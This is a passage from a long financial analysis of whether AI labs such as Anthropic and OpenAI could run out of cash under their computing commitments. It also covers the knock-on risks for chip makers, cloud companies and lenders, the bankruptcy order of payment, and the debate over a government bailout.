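The table includes the second row because EconoTimes' wording allows either reading. In every row the money runs out before the end of 2031, when the model question closes. But no row shows a crisis before 2029, so if Anthropic's shares became worthless by 2027 or 2028, something other than these bills would have to be the cause, such as a much larger round of orders. Anthropic has been adding to its commitments quickly, and the table includes no future ones.

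A company also gets into trouble before its cash reaches zero. Suppliers who see a customer's cash shrinking by $68 billion a year may ask for payment in advance, and banks may withdraw a credit line, so the dates in both tables are probably somewhat late.

Anthropic would need about $161 billion of annual revenue (117 ÷ 0.73) to cover $117 billion a year from sales, more than twice its current revenue. At 25% annual growth, it would reach that level in about four years, and its savings would easily last until then. But on the previous section's central assumptions, growth would have to be 46% a year to justify the share price at the first close. If growth fell between those two rates, Anthropic could pay everyone it owes and its shareholders could still do badly.

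### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts, and reports of its commitments mix contracts with plans. In late 2025 the usual figure was $1.4 trillion over about eight years, which came from its chief executive, Sam Altman. In February 2026 the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing power by 2030. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a company presentation five months later listed $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure over the same period. She warns that the two figures may not cover the same categories of spending, so some of the increase may come from a difference in definition.

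The firmest number comes from OpenAI's financial statements. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had about $665 billion of purchase commitments on 31 March 2026, mostly for computing power. It had no debt and spent only $46 million on long-lived assets that quarter. Accounting rules generally keep a promise to buy future services off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers them, so a company can appear to have almost no obligations while owing enormous sums in later years.

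The latest total for OpenAI's computing deals running to 2030 is about $750 billion, according to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. OpenAI made that estimate earlier in the year, so the current figure may be different. Anthropic owes about $452 billion by the end of 2030 and has higher sales. OpenAI's bill to 2030 is about 15 times its annualised revenue, and Anthropic's is about seven times.

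### How long OpenAI's cash will last

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, up from the $25 billion it forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027. It used $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the new forecast implies an average of almost $14 billion in each of the other three, an annual rate of $55 billion. According to 杨, OpenAI had more than $100 billion of cash at the end of September. At that annual rate, $100 billion would last until about the middle of 2028, and the higher estimate of $130 billion would last roughly half a year longer.

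The forecast that OpenAI will use $40 billion of its cash in 2027 assumes that revenue triples from $35 billion to $105 billion, which implies total spending of about $145 billion. OpenAI will start the year with about $97 billion, counting the $11 billion it has secured in its current funding round. If it spent the planned $145 billion but revenue only doubled to $70 billion, it would use $75 billion and have about $22 billion left. If revenue stayed at November's annualised rate of $50 billion, it would use $95 billion and finish the year with almost nothing.

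This is harsher than reality would be, because serving fewer customers costs less and the company would presumably cut its plans. Still, it shows how heavily OpenAI depends on next year's growth. Anthropic could have no growth in 2027 and use little of its savings.

By its own projections, OpenAI needs much more outside money. In the July presentation, the company forecast that it would use $278 billion of cash from 2026 to 2030, down from about $305 billion in a May forecast. *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (Dey, 2026) gives the same figure, rounded. After subtracting the cash OpenAI had probably used by September, the cash it held then and a full $20 billion from the current round, the company still has about $125 billion to raise. The $278 billion forecast could also be out of date because it predates the sharp rise in spending in the second half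 of 2026.

### The funding round and the delayed listing

*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report based on six people familiar with the round. In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, so it cut the target to as much as $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By the beginning of December, it had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit the rest. One financial adviser told the newspaper that no wealthy client had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

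OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June. It at first expected to list in 2026 but now plans to list in the first half of 2027. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improves.

Investors' complaints include the speed of OpenAI's spending and the lack of clear financial information, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. In September OpenAI told them that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had said a month before. Anthropic's listing made matters worse by giving them a company to compare it with. In the third quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, a far larger loss than Anthropic's on much lower sales. One investor in both companies told the Financial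 Times that their valuations should not be within 20% of each other, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

Labs can also borrow, as OpenAI plans to, but OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, so lenders charge it more. Blakeley (2026), in *OpenAI's doom loop*, thinks OpenAI may be at the start of a spiral in which losses put investors off, raising money costs more, and the losses grow. It is plausible that a lab's losses would grow this way, because a lab that can't pay for computing power will train weaker models and sell less.

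There is little evidence of a spiral so far. OpenAI is seeking a valuation still 47% above March's $852 billion, and investors have put in $11 billion at that valuation. A $20 billion round would pay for only four or five months of spending, so the company could do without it for now. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter and that it has nearly 100 million paying customers. The 2027 listing will be a more serious test, because by then OpenAI will have spent tens of billions of dollars more and will need to raise a much larger amount.

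### Could a lab get out of its promises?

People who think the commitments are less dangerous than they look usually make four points, and each is partly right.

**Suppliers can renegotiate.** A supplier that insists on full payment may end up with an empty data centre and a claim against a bankrupt customer, so it may prefer to accept less money or wait longer. Some of the bill may also disappear without negotiation, because Anthropic pays as suppliers hand over capacity and can cancel whatever Microsoft fails to deliver. According to Sean, Microsoft has already told investors that some of the capacity it rents from others is running late. But suppliers rarely give up money without getting something in return, and they might ask for new shares, which would dilute the existing owners.

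**Google and Amazon are both suppliers to Anthropic and shareholders in it.** At the record close of 3 December, Google's stake was worth about $215 billion, more than the $121.3 billion minimum that Anthropic owes it. Amazon's stake was worth about $237 billion, against a minimum of $110 billion. At those prices, either company would lose more if Anthropic's value fell to zero than if it cancelled its contract with Anthropic. But the stakes would shrink as Anthropic's position got worse. After a 90% fall, Google's would be worth about $22 billion, and the contract would matter far more to it than the shares. Google and Amazon also sell competing AI models, so they might not mind seeing Anthropic weakened.

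Some suppliers may lend Anthropic money for its own data centres. Forlini reports potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Such loans would postpone the cash problem but add to Anthropic's debts.

**The lab can resell spare capacity.** On the flat path, Anthropic would pay $117 billion a year for computing power but need only about $39 billion worth, its third-quarter level. If its contracts allowed it to resell the rest at half price, it would recover about $39 billion a year and have roughly $165 billion left at the end of 2030, instead of $23 billion.

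Whether Anthropic could get half price depends on why it had spare capacity. If it had lost its customers to OpenAI or Google, those companies would need more computing power and might pay well for it. If customers had lost interest in AI generally, everyone would be trying to sell at once. In early December The Information was already reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates. Resale is therefore better protection against one lab failing than against both failing.

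**The lab can cut training.** Most of Anthropic's computing power seems to go into research and training new models. Kahn puts the computing cost of research at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion for serving customers. Together, these exceed the roughly $9 billion Anthropic spent on computing power in those six months, so the research figure probably includes costs besides computing, but research still seems to take well over half.

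Cutting training would save Anthropic almost nothing on computing capacity it has already promised to pay for. The company would save money only on short-term contracts, deals it can cancel, and capacity it can resell or use for customers instead of buying more. In the third quarter, it could have avoided at least some of its $5 billion of short-term purchases this way. A lab that stops training also falls behind its rivals. Cutting training could get a lab through a bad year, but if the cuts lasted much longer, the lab would lose the revenue it needs to pay for the rest of its contracts.

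## The chip makers, cloud companies and lenders behind the labs

If a lab stops paying for computing power, the company that built the data centre loses money first. If that company borrowed to buy the chips, its lenders may lose money too. How far the losses spread depends on how much of the builder's income came from that lab, how much it owes and whether it can find another customer.

### How much depends on one lab

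Oracle probably has the most to lose if OpenAI fails. Press reports in September 2025 put OpenAI's contract with Oracle at about $300 billion over roughly five years, or about $60 billion a year. Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2025 was $57 billion. Oracle has to build the data centres before OpenAI pays to use them, so a default could leave it with the buildings, the chips and the debt.

Nvidia sells to nearly everyone, so its sales help show how much chip demand depends on a few labs. In its statement on the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", whereas several labs were now growing at once. That makes Nvidia less vulnerable to the failure of a single lab, especially if the lab's customers move to a rival that also needs chips. Having several growing customers protects Nvidia much less if investors lose confidence in all the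 labs at once.

secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits Nvidia's data-centre sales for the next quarter, the three months to 25 October, into $60.1 billion from "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion from everyone else. Sales to the second group, which includes specialised AI clouds as well as ordinary businesses, rose 195% in a year. Total data-centre sales rose 110%, so hyperscale sales must have risen about 71%, and the second group accounted for more than half of the growth. Some of the buyers in that group are financially strong, but on average they have much less cash to fall back on than Alphabet or Microsoft.

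### Can the cloud companies afford it?

Free cash flow is the cash a company generates from operations minus its capital spending. When it turns negative, the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. The table shows the cloud giants' and Oracle's 2025 accounts, which predate the largest increases in spending, along with the plans they announced early in 2026.

| Company | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Planned spending for 2026 | Main bond sales, September–November 2025 |
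|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $165bn | $91bn | $73bn | $175–185bn | about $25bn |
| Amazon | $140bn | $128bn | $11bn | about $200bn | $15bn |
| Meta | $116bn | $72bn | $44bn | $115–135bn | $30bn |
| Microsoft (year to June 2025) | $136bn | $65bn | $72bn | no annual figure | none |
| Oracle (year to May 2025) | $21bn | $21bn | −$0.4bn | about $50bn (year to May 2026) | $18bn |

In 2025 the four cloud giants could pay for their data centres out of their earnings. If cash from operations had stayed at that year's level, the spending planned for 2026 would have left Amazon about $60 billion short, Alphabet $15 billion and Meta $9 billion. Their businesses have been growing, so the real gaps are probably smaller. Oracle would have been about $29 billion short, more than its operations generated in the whole year.

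Bond sales don't account for all of the borrowing. In 2025, for example, Meta arranged about $27 billion of financing for a Louisiana data centre through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta rents the building, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. A fair comparison of these companies therefore includes their lease commitments as well as their reported debts.

The cloud giants could also cut back if demand disappeared. Most of their capital spending goes on future capacity, so they could reduce new orders within a year or so, although they would still have to honour leases and contracts already signed. Shareholders would lose the growth they had paid for, but the older businesses would still bring in cash.

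### Circular financing, traced through one deal

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer and the customer spends money with the supplier. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are a good example:

1. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic through its convertible notes.
2. Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, at least $110 billion of it over ten years, and Amazon records the payments as cloud revenue.
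3. Anthropic uses the computing power to train models and serve customers. Its own revenue rises, and investors value it more highly.
4. The higher valuation makes Amazon's notes worth more. In the third quarter of 2025 alone, Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments.

So both companies report growth, and Amazon reports it twice, as cloud revenue and as an investment gain. Investors who apply the same multiple to the investment gain as to cloud profit will overvalue Amazon, because the gain brings in no cash and would reverse if Anthropic's shares fell.

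But the cloud revenue looks real. The contract minimum averages $11 billion a year, so the $8 billion would cover less than nine months. Anthropic's operations also generated cash in 2026, so it could have paid Amazon without Amazon's money. This is fairly ordinary vendor finance, in which a seller helps a customer buy sooner or buy more.

Circular financing inflates demand when the customer could not have bought otherwise and has no prospect of paying from its own sales. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, but it has $2.5 billion less cash than before and some shares in the lab. If investors expect that profit every year and value the chip maker at 20 times its profits, the deal adds $150 billion to its market value. If the lab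 then fails, the chip maker has lost only the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips, but most of the $150 billion will disappear too. The telecom equipment makers that lent to their customers around 2000 had a version of this problem.

OpenAI is closer to the worrying case because it loses more than a dollar for every dollar of sales, so investors pay for much of its computing power. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the lab installed Nvidia's systems, but in early 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion instead. If OpenAI spent all $30 billion on Nvidia's chips within a year, that would be $7.5 billion a quarter, about 7% of Nvidia's recent data-centre sales.

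So direct circular financing can't explain most of Nvidia's revenue. The indirect kind is harder to measure and probably larger. Oracle and CoreWeave buy Nvidia's chips partly because OpenAI has promised to rent them, and OpenAI can keep that promise only if it finds new investors or far more customers. To judge any such chain, it helps to estimate how much of the money ultimately comes from people who use AI and would pay for it again next year.

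### How long does an AI chip last?

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, instead of deducting the whole price from the first year's profit. Accountants call this depreciation. If a company spends $100 billion on chips and spreads the cost evenly over three years, it deducts $33.3 billion a year. Over six years, it deducts $16.7 billion a year. If the chips bring in $40 billion a year after electricity and other running costs, the yearly profit before tax is $6.7 billion in the first case and $23.3 billion in the second, even though the company has paid the same amount of cash for the chips.

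The choice matters more while the company keeps buying chips. In the next table, it buys another $100 billion of them at the start of every year.

| Year | Depreciation over three years | Depreciation over six years | Extra profit from the longer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33bn | $17bn | $17bn |
| 2 | $67bn | $33bn | $33bn |
| 3 | $100bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| 4 | $100bn | $67bn | $33bn |
| 5 | $100bn | $83bn | $17bn |
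| 6 | $100bn | $100bn | none |

If spending stays level, the advantage peaks in the third year and vanishes in the sixth. The AI boom is at about the stage where the advantage is largest. If the chips turn out to be useless after three years, a company that assumed they would last six has to write off their remaining value at once. On a $100 billion purchase, that would be a $50 billion loss.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, wrote on X in November 2025 that the big cloud companies were spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, since the chips become outdated in two or three. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle would overstate its profits by about 27% and Meta by about 21%.

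Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they use them for that long. It pointed out that the A100, launched in 2020, was still heavily used and profitable. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without earning much.

The cloud companies disagree about how long servers last. From January 2025, Amazon cut the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half. It is hard to see how the same technology could justify opposite changes, though the companies may use their servers differently.

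The best evidence would be what customers pay to rent old chips. When computing power is scarce, as it was for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, customers use even old chips, which supports Nvidia's side. That could change quickly if rental rates keep falling. If Burry's estimates are right, the cloud giants' shares are more expensive relative to their true profits than they appear, but a 21% overstatement of profits would be far too little to make Meta's shares worthless. A shorter chip life could, however, bankrupt a company that has borrowed against its chips.

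### What happened at Nvidia

A sharp fall in Nvidia's shares in November and December 2026 began with its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The company's sales were doubling at the time, and in the quarter to 25 October it earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion.

Nvidia's independent directors opened an investigation on 8 November, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026). They wanted to know whether Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had broken the law or Nvidia's rules. US authorities had investigated Megaspeed over suspected shipments of restricted AI chips to China. Huang resigned a few days later, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, stood in for him. The board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days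 After Resignation*, 2026). In its announcement of 23 November, Nvidia called the vote unanimous, acknowledged "input from senior levels of the United States government" and promised to complete the investigation.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 November that the SEC was investigating Nvidia. Three days later Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that SEC enforcement staff were looking at possible accounting issues. The SEC declined to comment (Mensah, 2026, *Nvidia’s accounting is a focus of US SEC investigation, sources say*). Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day to close at $125.53. Reuters also cautioned that many such investigations end without any action (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*).

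Nobody outside the SEC seems to know what its Nvidia inquiry is about. The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) mentions one possible subject. In 2025 Nvidia began to report sales by the country of a customer's headquarters instead of its billing address, and Singapore disappeared from the breakdown. It is unclear whether the inquiry is related to that change.

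On 4 December Nvidia told the SEC that its quarterly report would be late. It had already published its results, but the full report adds detailed accounts and a discussion of risks. The company had found "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud before they reach the accounts. It blamed senior managers for failing to set the right tone and failing to disclose relationships that could create conflicts of interest. AsiaOne's *Nvidia delays 10-Q, admits management failings as scrutiny over Huang mounts* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to file within the five extra days the rules allow.

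| Subject | Confirmed by Nvidia or in testimony | Reported, alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Controls were weak, but Nvidia says this caused no misstatement in past results | Unnamed sources describe an SEC accounting inquiry |
| Leadership | Huang resigned and returned, and the board's investigation continues | Whether the board gave in to pressure from President Trump |
| Exports | Some chips have been smuggled to China, and Nvidia is re-checking certain shipments in Taiwan | Whether Nvidia broke export rules; Huang denies knowingly selling to customers who would divert chips |
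| Former Megaspeed executive | Huang had a relationship with her and did not tell the board | US intelligence suspects that she worked for China, which Beijing denies and Huang told senators he doesn't believe |

In the notice, Nvidia also said that investors should no longer rely on the conclusions its management and its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had reached about its internal controls, according to Gerut's *Nvidia is probing its ex-sales chief* (2026). Nvidia has not withdrawn the financial statements themselves. But it says it is examining the Taiwan shipments for any effect on its accounts as well as for compliance, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026), so it may still have to correct the statements.

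None of this resembles WorldCom's collapse so far. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter through dividends and share buybacks, and a company with fake profits can't easily keep paying out that much. Nvidia also forecasts $130 billion in sales for the following quarter without counting on any data-centre computing sales in China. But stricter enforcement could still reduce its sales if chips sold elsewhere later ended up in China.

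The main lesson for forecasting an AI crash is to choose evidence carefully. A 50% fall in Nvidia's shares is one of the six signs of a burst bubble in Polymarket's question, but a scandal can cause that fall even if demand for AI is strong.

### Who could survive a collapse in demand?

Nvidia is a harder case than the cloud giants because it depends on AI for most of its sales. Suppose its revenue fell 70% from the October quarter's level, to about $35 billion, and price cuts reduced its gross margin from 75% to 50%. It would still make money, because its gross profit of about $17 billion a quarter would exceed its $9 billion of operating expenses.

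Its own orders are a bigger danger. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. If half of that turned out to be useless and Nvidia had to pay anyway, the bill would be $195 billion, about six years of operating profit at the reduced level. A rough valuation shows what would be left for shareholders:

- An operating profit of $8.2 billion a quarter is about $33 billion a year, or perhaps $27 billion after tax.
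- At 15 times profit, the business would be worth about $405 billion.
- Subtracting the $195 billion leaves $210 billion.

With about 24.1 billion shares, Nvidia was worth roughly $3.0 trillion at the close on 20 November. A fall to $210 billion would be a severe loss of 93%, but the shares would still be worth something. The calculation leaves out Nvidia's cash, which would add to its value, and assumes that sales fall by no more than 70%, though they might fall further.

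The same slump would hurt the largest cloud companies less. If Alphabet bought $40 billion of chips with its own cash and their value fell by 30%, it would lose $12 billion, which is less than the cash its operations generated in an average month of 2025. Alphabet's shares would become worthless only if its advertising business also collapsed.

Now suppose a specialised data-centre firm buys the same $40 billion of chips with $32 billion of loans and $8 billion from shareholders. After a 30% fall, the chips are worth $28 billion, which is $4 billion less than the firm owes its lenders. The shareholders' stake is then worth nothing unless customers' contracts bring in enough to repay the loans.

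CoreWeave borrows against its chips and its customers' contracts, often through subsidiaries set up for a particular project. In the third quarter of 2025 it had revenue of $1.36 billion, an operating profit of $52 million and interest costs of $311 million, and it owed nearly $19 billion. It could pay its lenders despite the small operating profit because its largest cost, depreciation, takes no cash in the quarter. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its chips over six years. If the chips earn good money for only three years, the company was losing far more than its accounts showed.

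CoreWeave's customers are its other weak point. At the end of that quarter, it had $55.6 billion of contracted future revenue, and its contracts with OpenAI had a total value of $22.4 billion, about 40% of that. Microsoft and Meta are also big customers and could certainly pay. Nvidia, a shareholder, has agreed to buy, until 2032, computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. That would help in a mild downturn, but in a deep one Nvidia would have problems of its own, and $6.3 billion is only a third of what CoreWeave owed.

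CoreWeave has kept expanding since then and was among the first companies to receive Nvidia's newest systems in 2026. Expansion brings in more revenue but usually more debt. A forecaster should use its latest accounts to check how much debt is due in the next two years, what share of its contracts depends on OpenAI, and whether the contracts last as long as the loans.

Oracle falls between the two groups. Its database business would keep earning money without AI, but it had more than $100 billion of debt by late 2025. Losing OpenAI as a customer could plausibly cause a severe fall in its shares. The shares would become worthless only if Oracle's debts exceeded the value of its database business, which seems much less likely, though each new loan for data centres raises the risk.

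Official institutions worry about the lenders as well. In January 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, said companies were moving from funding AI with their own cash to funding it with debt. It estimated that private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system, had more than $200 billion in loans to AI companies. These loans are rarely traded, so losses may stay hidden until a borrower misses a payment. Lenders might then refuse new loans to all data-centre builders, including financially sound ones.

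The International Monetary Fund estimated in the same month that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points. That would noticeably slow the world economy, but the effect could be worse for a firm like CoreWeave, which has to refinance its debts regularly. A year without willing lenders could ruin its shareholders.

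## How shareholders could lose everything, and what could prevent it

When a company can't pay its debts, its shareholders can lose everything, even if it still has customers, staff and a good product. This is because shareholders are paid only after creditors.

### Who gets paid first

A bankrupt American company usually goes through Chapter 7 or Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code. Under Chapter 7, it stops operating and a trustee sells its assets. Under Chapter 11, it keeps operating while it negotiates with its creditors on a plan that a court must approve. The order of payment is much the same in both. According to FINRA, lenders with collateral come first, followed by other bondholders, lenders who agreed to be paid after them, owners of preferred shares and finally owners of ordinary shares. The SEC says suppliers and employees also come before ordinary shareholders, and warns that ordinary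 shares in a bankrupt company are likely to be worthless.

The labs' most important creditors are their suppliers, because the labs owe far more in future payments for computing power than in loans. A bankrupt company can reject a contract, and the supplier can then claim only what it has lost. If a lab has $100 billion left to pay and the supplier can rent the same capacity to someone else for $60 billion, the claim is about $40 billion. US law also limits a landlord's claim for a broken lease to between one and three years' rent.

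The technology critic Ed Zitron (2026) notes in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* that more than $435 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is non-cancellable. In a bankruptcy, its suppliers' claims could be much smaller than either figure, unless a slump had made computing power so cheap that they couldn't replace the lost income by selling it to other customers.

### Why shares keep some value until the end

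Shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts out of their own pockets. When the debts fall due, they keep whatever the company is worth beyond them:

value left for shareholders = the larger of (company's value − debts) and zero

This makes a share similar to an option, a contract that gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a fixed price. In effect, shareholders can buy the company back from its creditors by paying its debts, and they will do that only if the company is worth more than the debts. The economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton worked out this view in the early 1970s.

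Suppose a lab's business and cash are worth $30 billion today, but it has $40 billion of debt due in two years. By then, the lab will either have recovered or declined further.

| Outcome in two years | Chance | Company's value | Creditors receive | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 25% | $60bn | $40bn | $20bn |
| Further decline | 75% | $20bn | $20bn | nothing |
| Average | | $30bn | $25bn | $5bn |

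If we ignore interest and the extra return investors want for taking risks, the shares are worth $5 billion, even though the lab owes more than it is worth. If the shares were once worth $500 billion, their owners have lost exactly 99%, which already counts as a wipe-out under the model question although the shares still trade.

Uncertainty makes such shares more valuable. If the lab had a 10% chance of being worth $120 billion and a 90% chance of being worth $20 billion, the average would still be $30 billion, but the shares would be worth $8 billion. The future of any AI business is very uncertain, so a lab's shares could trade noticeably above zero long after its accounts looked hopeless. Shareholders of a failing lab also have a reason to favour a last expensive gamble, such as a huge training run, because creditors would bear most of the loss.

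The price of a lab's debt is a better warning of bankruptcy than its share price. Lenders who sell a company's bonds for 50 cents on the dollar don't expect to be repaid in full, and shareholders are paid only after lenders. If a lab has no traded debt, the nearest substitute is how quickly its suppliers demand payment.

### When sales fall short and investors refuse

The main route to zero has five steps: sales fall short of the bills, investors refuse to put in more money, suppliers refuse to change their contracts, no buyer offers more than the lab owes, and a court cancels the shares.

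Sales have to fall short for long enough to use up the lab's savings. Anthropic's savings would last until about 2029 even if its revenue halved, but OpenAI's could last only until the end of 2027 if its revenue stagnated and it didn't cut its plans. The clearest sign would be a year in which revenue stagnates while operations use more cash than planned. Another would be large payments to cloud companies for capacity the lab doesn't use. A successful new model could still end the shortfall at this stage, because customers move between labs within months.

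A lab that runs short of cash will try to sell new shares, and investors may still buy if the price is low enough. In the autumn of 2026, they balked at OpenAI's first asking price but invested at a lower one. OpenAI's existing owners would lose 99% only if new investors valued all the existing shares at $8.5 billion or less, which is 1% of the company's $852 billion valuation in March.

Large debts could make investors refuse to invest, even if the business was promising. Suppose they put $10 billion into the example lab. It would then be worth either $70 billion or $30 billion in two years, and it would still owe $40 billion. Even if the new investors received every share, those shares would be worth only $7.5 billion (a 25% chance of having $30 billion left after repaying the debt), because the rest of their money would go to the creditors. Economists call this debt overhang, and investors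 will stay away until the creditors agree to concessions.

Warning signs include a new funding round at a much lower valuation, loans in place of share sales, and another delay to OpenAI's listing. It is easy to read too much into weaker signs. *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?* (Tiarsmith, 2026) points to August 2026, when OpenAI spent $7 billion of its own money buying back employees' shares at an unchanged valuation, and its chief operating officer and chief revenue officer announced their departures within days. Three months later, investors were paying 47% more per share, judging by the headline valuations.

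The same article reports Zitron's estimate that OpenAI needs $100 billion to $200 billion a year to survive, more than its backers can comfortably provide. Even $100 billion is more than twice what OpenAI expects to use in either 2026 or 2027. OpenAI would use about that much in 2027 if its revenue didn't grow, so Zitron's estimate applies to a lab that is already in trouble.

### When suppliers and buyers won't help

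Creditors can remove a debt overhang by exchanging part of what a lab owes them for shares. Suppose the example lab's creditors swap $20 billion of their $40 billion in debt for 90% of the shares. The lab could then repay the remaining $20 billion in either outcome. On average, the creditors would receive $29 billion instead of $25 billion, and the old shareholders' stake would be worth $1 billion instead of $5 billion. The shareholders might accept because bankruptcy could leave them with nothing.

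The original shareholders would still have lost 99.8% of their $500 billion. To stay above the 1% threshold, they would have to keep more than half of the shares. So if partners convert their claims into shares, they may save a lab but still wipe out its original shareholders.

Some suppliers have strong reasons to negotiate. Zitron puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in its latest quarter at about $10 billion, or 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so if OpenAI failed, it would lose both a customer and an investment. Microsoft can wait to be paid, but a data-centre firm with its own loans may not be able to. Longer payment schedules, or new shares issued to suppliers, would show that renegotiation was under way, while demands for payment in advance would suggest that it was failing.

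WeWork had a similar mismatch between its bills and its sales. It leased offices for long terms and rented desks to customers who could leave at short notice. Investors valued it at $47 billion in January 2019. It later renegotiated or left hundreds of leases, and its biggest backer, SoftBank, put in billions more. The landlords' concessions probably delayed bankruptcy by a few years, but WeWork filed in November 2023, and the plan that took effect in June 2024 cancelled the old shares.

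A buyer could also save the shareholders by paying more than the lab owed. To keep them above the 1% threshold, it would have to leave Anthropic's shareholders about $22 billion, on the fully diluted count, or OpenAI's shareholders $8.5 billion. Several technology companies could afford that. But a buyer can get most of what it wants for less by waiting for bankruptcy and buying the models without the debts, or by hiring the staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to go, and OpenAI's investors would have received nothing for losing them.

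Competition authorities might also block a large cloud company from buying an AI lab. A deal in which a large company hired a lab's founders and licensed its models would be a sign that such a block was close. Investors would have to read the terms to see whether they would lose money, since Character.AI's backers profited from a deal like this.

A Chapter 11 court generally can't force creditors to accept a plan that gives shareholders anything unless it pays the creditors in full. The shareholders' last hope is that the company recovers while the case is open. The car-rental company Hertz filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most travel, and its shares fell below $1. A year later, travel was recovering and used cars were worth much more. Bidders competed for the company, and the old shareholders received cash, new shares and warrants worth about $8 for each share.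 A company normally publishes its plan weeks or months before the court rules on it, so shareholders can see in advance whether it would cancel their shares.

### Would the government step in?

The question became a public dispute on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Tangermann, *No Bailouts*). She was referring to the borrowing that pays for chips and data centres. With that guarantee, lenders would charge less because taxpayers would cover their losses.

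Friar withdrew the remark the same day. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. On 6 November David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, announced that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Altman then posted that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Tom's Hardware notes, however, that OpenAI had sought another kind of help by asking the government to make data centres eligible for manufacturing incentives. Unnamed officials confirmed the next day that a backstop was not being considered, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

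The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) describes a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the administration about its plans. She raised the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately tying itself to the government and the economy so that the government would have no choice but to rescue it.

Opposition to a rescue has since grown in Congress. In October 2026, Casar (2026) introduced a House resolution that opposes emergency loans, debt guarantees or capital injections for insolvent AI firms and favors ordinary bankruptcy instead. Twelve other Democrats joined him, including Maxine Waters. She will probably lead the House Financial Services Committee after the party's victory in the November elections, according to *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026). In the Senate, Schiff took the same position in *No AI company is too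 big to fail* (2026).

Luckey (2026) points out in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* that the resolution is nonbinding. It also lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. An older law is a firmer obstacle to a bailout. Since 2010, the Federal Reserve has had to offer emergency loans to a broad group of borrowers, and it may not lend to insolvent ones, so it can't rescue a single failing lab.

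Sacks argued that if one lab fails, others will take its place. That is a good reason to let one lab go bankrupt, but it doesn't apply if they are all failing. A government worried about China or about military uses of AI might then change its mind. Trump's administration has already shown that it will invest in a company it considers strategic. It took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025.

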